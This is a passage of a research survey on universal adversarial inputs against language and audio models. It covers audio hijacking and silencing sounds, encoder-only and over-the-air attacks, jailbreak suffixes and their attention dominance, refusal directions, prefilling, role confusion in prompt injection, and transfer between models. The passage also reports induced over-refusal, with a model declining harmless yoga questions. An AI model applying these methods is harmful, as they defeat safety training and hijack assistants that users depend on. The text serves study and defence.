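To test whether a longer recording dilutes the attention that the altered part receives, the researchers doubled the altered segment to 30 seconds. The behavior rate for ten-minute recordings rose from 58% to 89%.

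A longer altered segment seems to help the attacker even when its share of the recording stays the same, so proportion can't be the whole explanation. The behavior rate was 76% with 15 seconds altered in a five-minute recording and 89% with 30 seconds altered in a ten-minute one, though both segments make up 5% of the recording. The longer segment probably helps because the optimization has more audio to adjust.

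The researchers optimized the segment separately for each length, with the rest of the recording in place. The table therefore measures how hard it is to build an attack into a long recording, not how well a finished clip would work if a user put it next to an hour of other audio. The experiment also covers only one model and one of the easier aims. An attack that aims for a precise tool call might fail at shorter lengths.

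### Sounds that work with other recordings

An AudioHijack clip can be reused across requests, but an attacker who wants to use a different song has to optimize again. Earlier work on speech recognition produced a sound that could be reused across recordings. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina, Ma and colleagues optimized a 0.64-second sound to play before any speech and make Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognizers, end its transcript at once. Across eight versions of Whisper, the attack worked on more than 97% of unseen recordings from the same collection and more than 92% from three other collections, including lectures and television programs.

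The few failures were mostly long recordings. For the medium-sized multilingual version, the recordings where the attack failed had transcripts of 43 words on average, compared with 17 for the others. The attack still cut those transcripts to about 25 words.

The sounds were less reliable when the researchers had Whisper translate speech into English instead of transcribing it. The smallest model still produced no text at least 94% of the time, but the medium-sized one did so only 11% to 51% of the time, depending on the language. So a sound that works on nearly every recording can still fail when the user asks the model to do a different task.

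Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, extended the method to models that accept typed instructions. A 0.64-second sound played before the speech never silenced Qwen2-Audio, Alibaba's open model, but a 3.2-second sound silenced it on almost every unseen recording. The researchers had optimized the longer sound with a request to transcribe the speech, but it still worked on 85% to 100% of English recordings when they asked for a French translation or the speaker's gender. It worked less often on some other languages. With the translation request, it worked on 59% of German recordings.

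The researchers designed another sound to override the user's request without silencing the model. When the user asked for a French translation, the model transcribed the English speech instead. It got 6.3% of words wrong, compared with 5.2% when the researchers simply asked for a transcript. The same sound worked when the user asked for a Chinese translation, a request the researchers had not used when optimizing the sound.

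The sound only partly overrode a different kind of request. When asked to identify the speaker's gender and reply in French, the model still gave the correct gender 91.5% of the time, but it answered mostly in English. The sound had apparently changed the language of the answer more than the task. A version optimized on human transcripts instead of the model's own disrupted the gender task much more, and the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering. Two sounds that look equally effective on translation requests can therefore behave differently on another kind of request.

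Ma and colleagues also built sounds meant to affect the model only for some speakers. One silenced the model for 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another silenced it for 93% of Chinese recordings and no English ones. Like the images that work only with a particular question, these sounds are meant to have no effect in many contexts. Someone who tested the second sound only on English speech would still get transcripts, though with more errors than usual.

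### Attacking only the encoder

An attacker may not need the language model's weights at all. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, used only the encoder of Qwen2-Audio, which is a version of Whisper's and is publicly available. They recorded a synthetic voice speaking a command and looked for one quiet noise that, when added to any speech, would make the encoder's output resemble its output for that command. If Aₜ is the output for the noisy speech at moment t and Bₜ the output for the command, the attacker minimizes the average of

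1 − cos(angle between Aₜ and Bₜ)

over all moments and many recordings. The loss is zero when the two outputs point in the same direction throughout.

The researchers tested three such universal perturbations on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. The model's transcript matched the command exactly in 92.6% of cases for "Unlock the door" and 91.5% for "I will delete your data". For "Hey Qwen" the rate was 72.8%, even counting alternative spellings of the name. Random noise of the same strength never produced the target phrase.

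In this design the encoder processes the sound before the language model combines it with the typed request, so the noise should affect the encoder the same way whatever the user types. The final answer can still depend on the request. A model asked to transcribe a false command will write it down, but a model asked to count the speakers might ignore it. Ziv and colleagues measured only transcripts, so their results are strong evidence that one noise can make a model mishear many speakers, but much weaker evidence that it can make the model obey a false command.

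### Jailbreaks with sound

In *I am bad* (2025), Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins varied both the recording and the request. They attacked SALMONN, an audio-language model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, using the same 66 hateful sentences that Qi and colleagues had used to build their jailbreak image. They optimized a one-second burst of noise to play before four recordings, tested it on a fifth, and repeated this until each of the five had been left out once. On average, the model gave a toxic answer to 28.3% of the harmful requests it had refused without the noise, compared with 8% for random noise. The modest rate may partly reflect overfitting, since each burst was optimized on only four recordings.

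When the researchers examined how the model's components processed the noise, they found that Whisper transcribed some of the strongest jailbreaks as hostile first-person statements, even though they sounded meaningless to people. This resembles the recognizable shapes in universal perturbations for images, and supports the idea that such inputs contain features the model has already learned. But quieter versions left the transcript unchanged and still succeeded up to 40% of the time, so hidden speech can't explain every case.

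*AudioJailbreak* (2025) also describes a perturbation that works with different user prompts. It simulates room echo during optimization so that the perturbation still works when played aloud.

### Noise played through the air

Sound changes when it passes through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Gupta and colleagues found that recording the jailbreaks with a phone reduced their success more than any other distortion they tested. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) designed the attack in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* for this setting. They played four seconds of noise from a laptop, recorded it with a phone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio. They counted the attack as successful if the answer contained a chosen phrase, such as "Hey Qwen".

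Noise that worked perfectly as a file failed every time after playback. The researchers then optimized the noise x under random distortions A, minimizing the average loss L(A(x)). The distortions shift x in time, add other noise to it or remove some of its frequencies. Success after playback rose to 100% with all three distortions, but only to 70% when no other noise was added. In effect, an attacker can treat the room as another part of the context and average over its variations.

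That 100% comes from ten answers generated with different random seeds and an empty user prompt, so it doesn't show that the noise overrides whatever a user says. The researchers tried one other system prompt, which told the model to ignore background noise, and the attack for "Hey Qwen" still succeeded every time. They acknowledge that their test leaves out the separate wake-word detection and password checks that a real assistant might have.

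In a second experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues added noise to people's speech to make the model misunderstand it. They optimized one noise on 100 clips, then tested it by adding it digitally to 2,000 others. An attempt counted as a success if the model was less certain of its transcript than it was for 99% of clean clips. The optimized noise succeeded 62.75% of the time, compared with 17.15% for random noise of similar strength. The same noise can be reused across speakers, but the attacker can't control what the model writes instead.

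Most of these sounds have therefore passed a serious test on either recordings or requests, but not both:

| Study | Sound | New recordings | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | An altered 15-second recording | Not tested | 100 per clip, 79–96% on average |
| Raina and colleagues | A 0.64-second opening | Over 97% | Translation only, 11–51% on the medium-sized model |
| Ma and colleagues, silencing | A 3.2-second opening | 97–100% in English | Two requests, 85–100% in English |
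| Ziv and colleagues | Noise over the whole recording | 73–93% | Not tested |
| Gupta and colleagues | A one-second opening | Five, each left out once, 28% | Harmful requests, in the same test |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, chosen phrase | Noise played alone | Not tested | One new system prompt, 100% |

Ma and colleagues' opening sounds come closest to passing both, but they were tested with only two alternative requests, compared with 100 for each AudioHijack clip.

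### What an attacker loses by using one fixed sound

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognizer that normally gets about 2% of words wrong. Each attack could disturb three seconds of speech, with the same limit on loudness. A single universal perturbation for all speakers raised the error rate to 13.8% on average. An adaptive attack raised it to 27.9% by using a language model to predict the speaker's next words from the first few seconds of speech, then shaping the noise to fit the prediction.

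The researchers argue that a fixed perturbation can't exploit weaknesses specific to one sentence, because the optimization averages over many sentences. An input chosen before seeing the context is therefore less effective, but how much less is uncertain because the searches were imperfect. Xie and colleagues also optimized a separate perturbation for each recording, using the complete recording and its correct transcript, and the average error rate was only about 14%. The best tailored perturbation does at least as well as any other, including the universal one, so a better search would have reached at least 27.9%. A better search might also have found a stronger universal perturbation, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than measured.

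## What inside a language model lets one input outweigh the rest of its context?

An attacker who must choose an input in advance succeeds less often, but the input can still override most of the contexts in which it appears. Four properties of language models could explain why. All parts of the context share a limited amount of attention. Refusal depends on a few internal directions and on the first words of the answer. Instructions and data arrive in one stream. Images and sounds give an attacker many values to adjust. Researchers have mostly tested these properties on different attacks, so an explanation of a jailbreak may not apply to a hijacked voice assistant.

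### Attention as a competition

A language model processes its input in layers, and each layer contains several attention operations, called heads, that work side by side. A head gives every earlier token a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If n adversarial tokens each score s points higher than N other tokens, their attention share is

n·eˢ / (n·eˢ + N)

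Suppose there are 50 adversarial tokens and 500 others. If all have equal scores, the adversarial tokens get 50/550, or 9%, of the attention. If their scores rise by 3, each counts as much as 20 ordinary tokens, because e³ ≈ 20, and their share becomes 67%. With 5,000 other tokens the share falls to 17%, but a further rise of ln 10, or about 2.3, restores it to 67%. A longer context therefore weakens a fixed input, but the attacker needs only another 2.3 in score to offset each tenfold increase in the number of other tokens. Real tokens don't all have the same score, and the user's question may score highly too.

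The experiments with long recordings fit this pattern. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of sound, 45 seconds remained unaltered in a one-minute recording and 585 seconds, 13 times as much, in a ten-minute recording. To keep the same share of attention in the longer recording, the altered segment would need scores about ln 13 ≈ 2.6 points higher. The attack was less reliable on longer recordings, and doubling the length of the altered segment recovered most of the lost reliability. But the researchers reported only success rates for these recordings, not attention shares, and the longer segment also gave them more sound to adjust.

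### Suffixes that dominate the last tokens before the answer

GCG's suffixes differ greatly in how many requests they work on. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used these differences to look for the cause. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, each optimized for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. They defined a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it succeeded. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

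The researchers first looked for the path by which a suffix affects the answer. Attention is the only operation that passes information between tokens, so the suffix had to act through it. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time. The attack almost always failed when they blocked attention from the final template tokens, the markers between the user's message and the model's answer. It failed only occasionally when they blocked attention from the opening words of the answer.

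The suffix does more than make the model begin by agreeing. When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening themselves and blocked the path again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes.

Next they took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. For each pair, they copied the attention outputs at the final template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their prompts still contained the ineffective suffix. The path through these few tokens is thus necessary for the attack and usually sufficient.

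To measure how strongly a suffix uses this path, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. In each layer, the attention output at the last template token is a sum of vectors, with a contribution from every earlier token. If Y is the total and Y_T the part that comes from a group of tokens T, the score is

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

For example, suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 12/16 = 0.75 and the rest has 0.25. The scores add to one, and a group whose vector points against the total has a negative score. Dominance is more informative than attention share because a token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute a short vector, or one that other tokens cancel.

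On 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request itself contributed much less than usual.

The researchers then averaged each suffix's dominance over several requests and compared it with its universality. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation at layer 20 was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), where one would mean identical rankings. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. The correlation also appeared when they measured dominance only in attempts that ended in a refusal, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

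A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in the ranks unexplained. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because the 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 searches, and the intermediate versions kept from each search may resemble each other.

The blocking and copying experiments give causal evidence about the path, but the evidence linking dominance to universality is correlational. The closest to a causal test of that link was a new search that also rewarded attention to the suffix. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The smaller rise on Qwen2.5, from 35.1% to 38.6%, could be chance. Even the larger gains are not conclusive, because the extra reward may have changed the suffixes in other ways.

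All of these suffixes came from GCG or close variants of it, and no model had more than eight billion parameters. The tests varied only the harmful request. Nobody has shown that dominance predicts whether a suffix will still work with a new system prompt or in a long conversation.

### Attention in other attacks

Chen and colleagues found a similar competition in audio models. With an unaltered recording, Voxtral-Mini gave far more attention to the user's request than to the audio. Clips that succeeded drew more attention than clips that failed. A clip optimized for one pair of requests drew less attention than the request until the researchers added their attention term, after which it drew slightly more.

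These measurements are not directly comparable with the dominance scores, because Chen and colleagues averaged attention weights over all heads and layers as the model produced its answer. The minimum share they required was far below the 67% in the worked example. A small average may be enough if a few heads matter much more than the others.

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) uses suffixes that are invisible on screen, and attention also shifts from the harmful question to these suffixes. This is again only a correlation, but it extends the pattern to a different kind of suffix.

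A long context can help an attacker. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack that adds a long stretch of harmless reasoning to a harmful request. The model then attends less to the harmful words, and its internal refusal signal weakens. Interventions on particular attention heads confirmed their causal role. Whether extra text protects a model therefore depends on whether it draws attention away from the attacker's instruction or from the evidence that a request is harmful.

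An adversarial input doesn't always need attention when the payload appears. Dobre and colleagues' hidden images received no attention by then, but they still affected the output through the cached numbers of later text. Measuring attention to the image only during the final answer would have missed the attack.

Every input must act through attention somewhere, so competition for attention is a testable explanation of universality only if it predicts how much attention an attack needs. It implies that adding neutral text to a conversation should weaken a finished universal input as the input's share of attention falls, and that inputs with high dominance should keep working through more added text. If success did not depend on attention share or dominance, the explanation would be a poor one.

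### Refusal along a few directions

One input could work with many harmful requests if the model's refusals all depended on the same internal signal. To look for such a signal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it, on harmful and harmless requests. They subtracted one average from the other:

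r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the following step erases that direction from an activation x:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For instance, if r̂ is (1, 0), removing that direction turns the activation (3, 2) into (0, 2). The researchers tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Without the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers added r instead, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

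A universal suffix might therefore work by suppressing this one signal, rather than by overcoming refusal separately for each request. Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model with 128 harmful requests. The suffix lowered the refusal signal to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This connects refusal to the competition for attention, but the evidence comes from a single suffix and a small model.

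Even after the direction is erased, an operator's system prompt can still lead at least some models to refuse through another mechanism. After the researchers permanently removed the direction from Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests in a standard test when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

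Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 sets of requests, including harmful ones and ones that were too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and some pairs were almost perpendicular. But adding any of them made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond its abilities.

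A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) describes research by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal can remain after the refusal disappears. The paper also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who replace the single refusal direction with cones of directions that can each control refusal.

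Even so, refusal seems to depend on a small part of the network. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) suppressed one feature in eight of a model's hundreds of attention heads. Llama-3 then complied with 95.0% of harmful requests and Llama-2 with 81.6%, both up from about 0%. Changing random heads did not have this effect. The paper does not claim that real attacks always work this way.

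Researchers could test this account by measuring the refusal signal under many universal suffixes. If some suffixes produced harmful answers while the signal stayed as strong as it is in refused requests, they would have to work another way. The account already doesn't explain all universal inputs. Many injected payloads are harmless instructions that the model would never refuse, and Chen and colleagues built clips that make a model refuse ordinary requests, which suppressing the refusal signal could not do.

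### The first words of the answer

Refusal behavior is also concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training. The two versions assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens of harmful answers, but similar probabilities to later tokens.

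This is fragile because the probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful opening to 0.001 but leaves a 0.9 probability that the model will finish the answer once it has begun. The whole harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0009. If a suffix raises the probability of the opening to 0.9, the probability of the whole answer rises to 0.81, even though the model is no more likely than before to finish an answer it has begun.

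The researchers suggest that training leaves this gap because it rarely covers answers that begin by complying with a harmful request. People don't normally write examples in which someone starts to explain how to commit a crime and then refuses. When a model learns from its own answers, it soon refuses almost all harmful requests from the start, so it gets little practice at stopping partway through an answer.

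The opening of an answer has a strong effect even in a model without safety training. The base Llama-2 7B, which has had no such training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

To test whether this weakness explains the attacks, they trained Llama-2 further on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They compared the attack success rates before and after:

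| Attack | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training almost eliminated the prefilling attacks but reduced GCG's success only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. If GCG suffixes worked only by producing an agreeable opening, we would expect both attacks to drop by a similar amount. Ben-Tov and colleagues' results also suggest that the suffixes do more than this, since blocking the suffix's path often stopped the attack even after an agreeable opening. Shallow training therefore explains only part of the success of universal suffixes.

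The weakness remains in at least some recent models, as the prefilling attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, but safety training doesn't have to produce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that lowered the probability of unsafe tokens throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect averaged 2.7 times that of a standard method, and the models also resisted prefilling better.

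A model may also continue to detect harm while it writes a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn into the middle of such answers. The activations at these markers clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. So shallow training may leave the model with information about harm that it doesn't reliably act on.

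This suggests a stricter test than the one in the table. A researcher could optimize universal suffixes against a model whose safety training covers the entire answer. If the suffixes worked as well as they do on an ordinary model, the first few tokens would matter much less than Qi, Panda and colleagues suppose.

### No enforced boundary between instructions and data

Many computers can mark parts of their memory as data that the processor must not execute, but an ordinary language model has no such mechanism. A word has the same initial vector whether it appears in the operator's instructions or on a stranger's web page, and the model has to infer from the context whether the word is part of an instruction it should follow.

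*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives models an explicit distinction between instructions and data. It rotates the initial vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a), and leaves instructions unchanged. The software that assembles the input decides which tokens are data, so an attacker can't change their status by writing something that looks like a role marker. The researchers then trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with no examples of attacks.

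With the rotation, average attack success on four tests of indirect prompt injection fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, 15.3% to 8.8%, 45.6% to 28.1% and 45% to 36%. The comparison models already had special markers around data and a prompt that explained them. The benefit varied, and Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with the rotation on the last test.

Zverev and colleagues also took a trained model and gave injected text the unrotated vectors that normally mark instructions. The model then followed the injected instruction almost twice as often, although the words were the same. This is good causal evidence that the lack of a distinction between instructions and other text contributes to prompt injection.

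Distinguishing instructions from data in the first layers is not enough if later layers lose the distinction. An earlier method adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them. With this method, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly in the first layers, but in later layers it did little better than on an ordinary model. The method hardly improved resistance to prompt injection.

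Chat models have role markers, but the style of a text can outweigh them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces this effect inside the models. The researchers placed identical neutral text inside the markers for different roles and trained a classifier to recognize the role from the model's activations. Because the text was the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

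They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. It assigned text in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the markers labeled the whole conversation as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected text caused the least role confusion and 70% when it caused the most.

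Ye and colleagues also tested how closely models check text that sounds like their own reasoning. They added forged reasoning to harmful requests. Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. The models apparently treated the forgery as a conclusion they had already reached.

Role confusion could make an input universal, because text that sounds like the user or the model might gain that role's authority in any conversation. The fake instruction tags in the Neural Exec triggers fit this idea. But Ye and colleagues generated new reasoning for each harmful request, so they did not test a single fixed text. It also isn't obvious which role a string of broken code and punctuation would imitate.

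Researchers could apply the role classifier to optimized triggers. If it classified successful triggers as ordinary web text, role confusion would not explain them. Researchers could also optimize new triggers against a model with rotated data tokens. If those triggers succeeded as often as triggers for ordinary models, the missing boundary would matter less than the results on ready-made injections suggest.

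### More values to adjust

Bailey and colleagues' image attacks provide the best evidence that the freedom to adjust an image or sound matters. Their fixed-sentence attack went from never working to almost always working when the permitted pixel change doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. A larger pixel change adds no tokens, so the number of competing tokens can't explain the jump, although the larger change may have helped the image attract more of the model's attention.

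Attackers seem to need the most freedom to alter the input when the payload must be exact. If a model produces each correct token of a 20-token output with a probability of 0.9, the whole output appears 12% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it appears 82% of the time. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that limiting how much sound the attacker could alter hurt malicious links and tool calls more than other payloads.

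SpeechGPT's small vocabulary removes only some of this freedom. Each choice among its 1,000 audio tokens carries about 10 bits, compared with about 14 for a vocabulary of 16,300. With either vocabulary, a recording of many tokens can take an enormous number of forms.

A universal input does not need many adjustable values. The suffixes in Ben-Tov and colleagues' collection were only 20 tokens long, and a single word was enough to mislead some early text classifiers. The number of adjustable values probably has more effect on how easily an attacker can find an input, and how precisely it controls the output, than on whether the model has a weakness to exploit.

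An experimenter could test whether longer altered clips work better because they give the attacker more sound samples to change. The test would keep the clip's length, and therefore its number of tokens, fixed but let the attacker change only half of the samples. If the attack succeeded no less often, the longer clips in earlier experiments must have worked better for another reason, such as their larger share of the model's attention.

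### One explanation or several routes?

All these attacks involve attention, but attention alone can't explain them. When a user asks for a summary of a long report, the model should attend heavily to the report without letting it take control of the answer. An adversarial input also has to make the model treat its content as something to act on, or weaken the signals that would normally stop the model from doing so.

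Different attacks may outweigh the rest of the context in different ways but still converge at a late stage of the model. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) studied prompt injection in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Interventions in the final third of a model's layers had the most influence on whether it obeyed an injection. Stealthy attacks followed different paths through the early layers but converged on the same late stage. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who studied jailbreaks rather than injections, found their strongest correlation on Gemma2-2B at layer 20 of 26, also in the final third.

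The convergence has limits. In the same study of prompt injection, a method for detecting attacks at this stage transferred poorly to naturally worded and indirect injections, even though the stage stayed in the same place. These attacks may affect the same decision through different internal patterns. Prefilling works differently because it starts the answer for the model.

The evidence therefore favors several routes over a single mechanism, at least for text. The question is still open for images and audio, because the experiments that blocked paths, erased refusal directions and rotated data tokens all used text. Researchers could repeat the copying experiment across media. They would copy the activations at the final template tokens from a conversation where a text trigger produced a certain payload into one where an image or sound clip had failed to produce it. If the payload then appeared,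 the attacks would share at least the last part of their route. If copying worked only between attacks in the same medium, separate explanations would be more plausible.

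## Does an input that works in every conversation also work on every model?

An input that works in nearly every conversation with one model can fail in every conversation with another. Most of the experiments so far tested inputs on the models used to build them. Transfer to other models matters most when the target is a commercial model with secret weights. Attackers can't compute gradients for such a model, so they usually build the input on a public model, called a surrogate, and then try it on the target.

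Early results suggested that adversarial inputs would often transfer between models. Some universal perturbations for image classifiers worked on other networks, and the suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on open models in 2023 also jailbroke some commercial chatbots. Transfer has been less common for images aimed at language models.

### Images that worked only on the models used to build them

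Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models that accept images. Each has a vision encoder, a language model and a small connector network between them. The researchers optimized images to make harmful answers likely across many requests.

The researchers first attacked 30 of the models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model used to create it, and finding one took about as long when the language model had received safety training as when it hadn't. No image worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

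Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether optimizing an image over several models helps it work on new models, as optimizing over several contexts helps it work in new contexts. They built three images, each on a different group of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group on new requests, but none outside it. Each was also no harder to find than an image for a single model. They suggest that an image may have enough adjustable pixels to exploit eight separate weaknesses at once, so the search never has to find a weakness the models share.

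The attack did partly transfer between closely related models. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored answers for how harmful and helpful they were. With one image, answers from the model it was made for scored about 87.5%. On three models that had started from identical weights but had seen additional training data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Continued training on the same data also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the same model scored about 40% with the image, not much above the 30% it scored without an attack.

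No image transferred to one close relative, whose developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. For the other close relatives, optimizing an image over eight similar models produced almost complete transfer. These results suggest that the connector matters a great deal. But Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find a widely transferable image does not show that none exists.

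### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that two models may respond to the same inputs in the same way but store the information differently. This would explain why an attack on the input can transfer between them, while an attack on the stored representation usually can't.

Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w·φ(x). A second network uses

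φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x), so the two networks agree on every input.

If an attacker adds δ to the input, both networks compute w·φ(x + δ), so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker adds δ to the representation instead, the first output changes by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w. For example, suppose the first network stores a picture's "catness" in its first number and its brightness in its second, and outputs the first number. The second network stores them in the opposite order and outputs its second number. Adding 1 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

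The researchers also calculate how much of the effect carries over if Q is a random rotation and the attacker uses the most damaging δ of a given length for the first network. Ignoring sign, the effect on the second network averages about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. With H = 4,096, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect has the opposite sign. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect survives, in either direction, is less than three in a billion. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so these numbers illustrate the argument but don't predict actual transfer rates.

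To test the idea, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Universal perturbations of the pixels worked about as well or slightly worse on copies the researchers had not attacked. Perturbations of a hidden layer worked on the attacked copies but rarely on others. The exceptions were mostly in the first layer, where the copies may not yet have diverged much.

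They found the same contrast in language models. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that an attacker feeds directly into the model in place of text tokens. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on independently developed ones, although the attack was also unreliable on the original model. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had trained on different data or for different lengths of time. The average cosine similarity between the internal representations of these versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

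Adversarial text suffixes sometimes transferred between the same kind of vision-language models that had resisted the transfer of adversarial images. Suffixes built on two models at a time and tried on 14 others, without any image, had success rates from 0% to 100%. The rates were often higher when the models shared a language model.

The theorem doesn't directly explain why images failed to transfer, because a picture is also an input, and the same adversarial picture would work on two models that computed exactly the same function. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that, for the language model, an image is more like a change to its internal representation, because each connector translates images differently. When they compared the connectors' outputs, no two models represented the same pictures similarly.

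They then optimized changes to the connector's output instead of the pixels, and these did transfer. This supports the idea that the connector is the obstacle, but someone who posts a picture online can't edit a connector's output. Oddly, the changes transferred at the stage where the models' representations looked so different. Similarity at that stage, at least as the researchers measured it, can't be necessary for transfer.

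### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied text jailbreaks on 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, generated ten answers to each of the 10,329 prompts, and used a language model to score every answer from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest score. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9.

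To measure similarity, the researchers gave two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest internal representations in each model. The similarity score is

(neighbor pairs found in both models) / (neighbor pairs found in either model)

If every list of 100 neighbors shares 50 entries with the other model's list, the score is 50/150, or one third.

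An input's strength on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models were similar. Among very similar models, it was never a poor predictor. It also predicted success well for some dissimilar pairs, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee safety. The relationship between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This was only a correlation, so Angell and colleagues then made models more similar. They trained one model, the student, to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests, a process called distillation. They also trained the student on its own refusals to preserve its safety training. In one case, training a Qwen student on answers from one of Google's Gemma models raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the student, including new GCG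 suffixes built on it, then worked better on the model it had imitated. Distillation may change more than similarity, but the experiment still shows that an attacker can build a better surrogate without sending the target any harmful requests.

Both papers link transfer to similar representations, but they define similarity differently. Rotating a model's internal representations doesn't change which prompts are neighbors, so a rotated copy would get a perfect score on Angell and colleagues' similarity measure. Yet Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues predict that representation attacks would fail to transfer to that copy. Matching neighbors probably indicate that two models interpret text in similar ways, which is what a text jailbreak needs to transfer. An attack that inserts numbers directly into a model needs a stricter match, in which the representations themselves line up without being rotated.

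### An image that worked on several models

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraBreak, an attack that produced an image that worked on models from several families. The attack built this image on a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL, whereas the earlier images had failed to transfer even when built on eight models.

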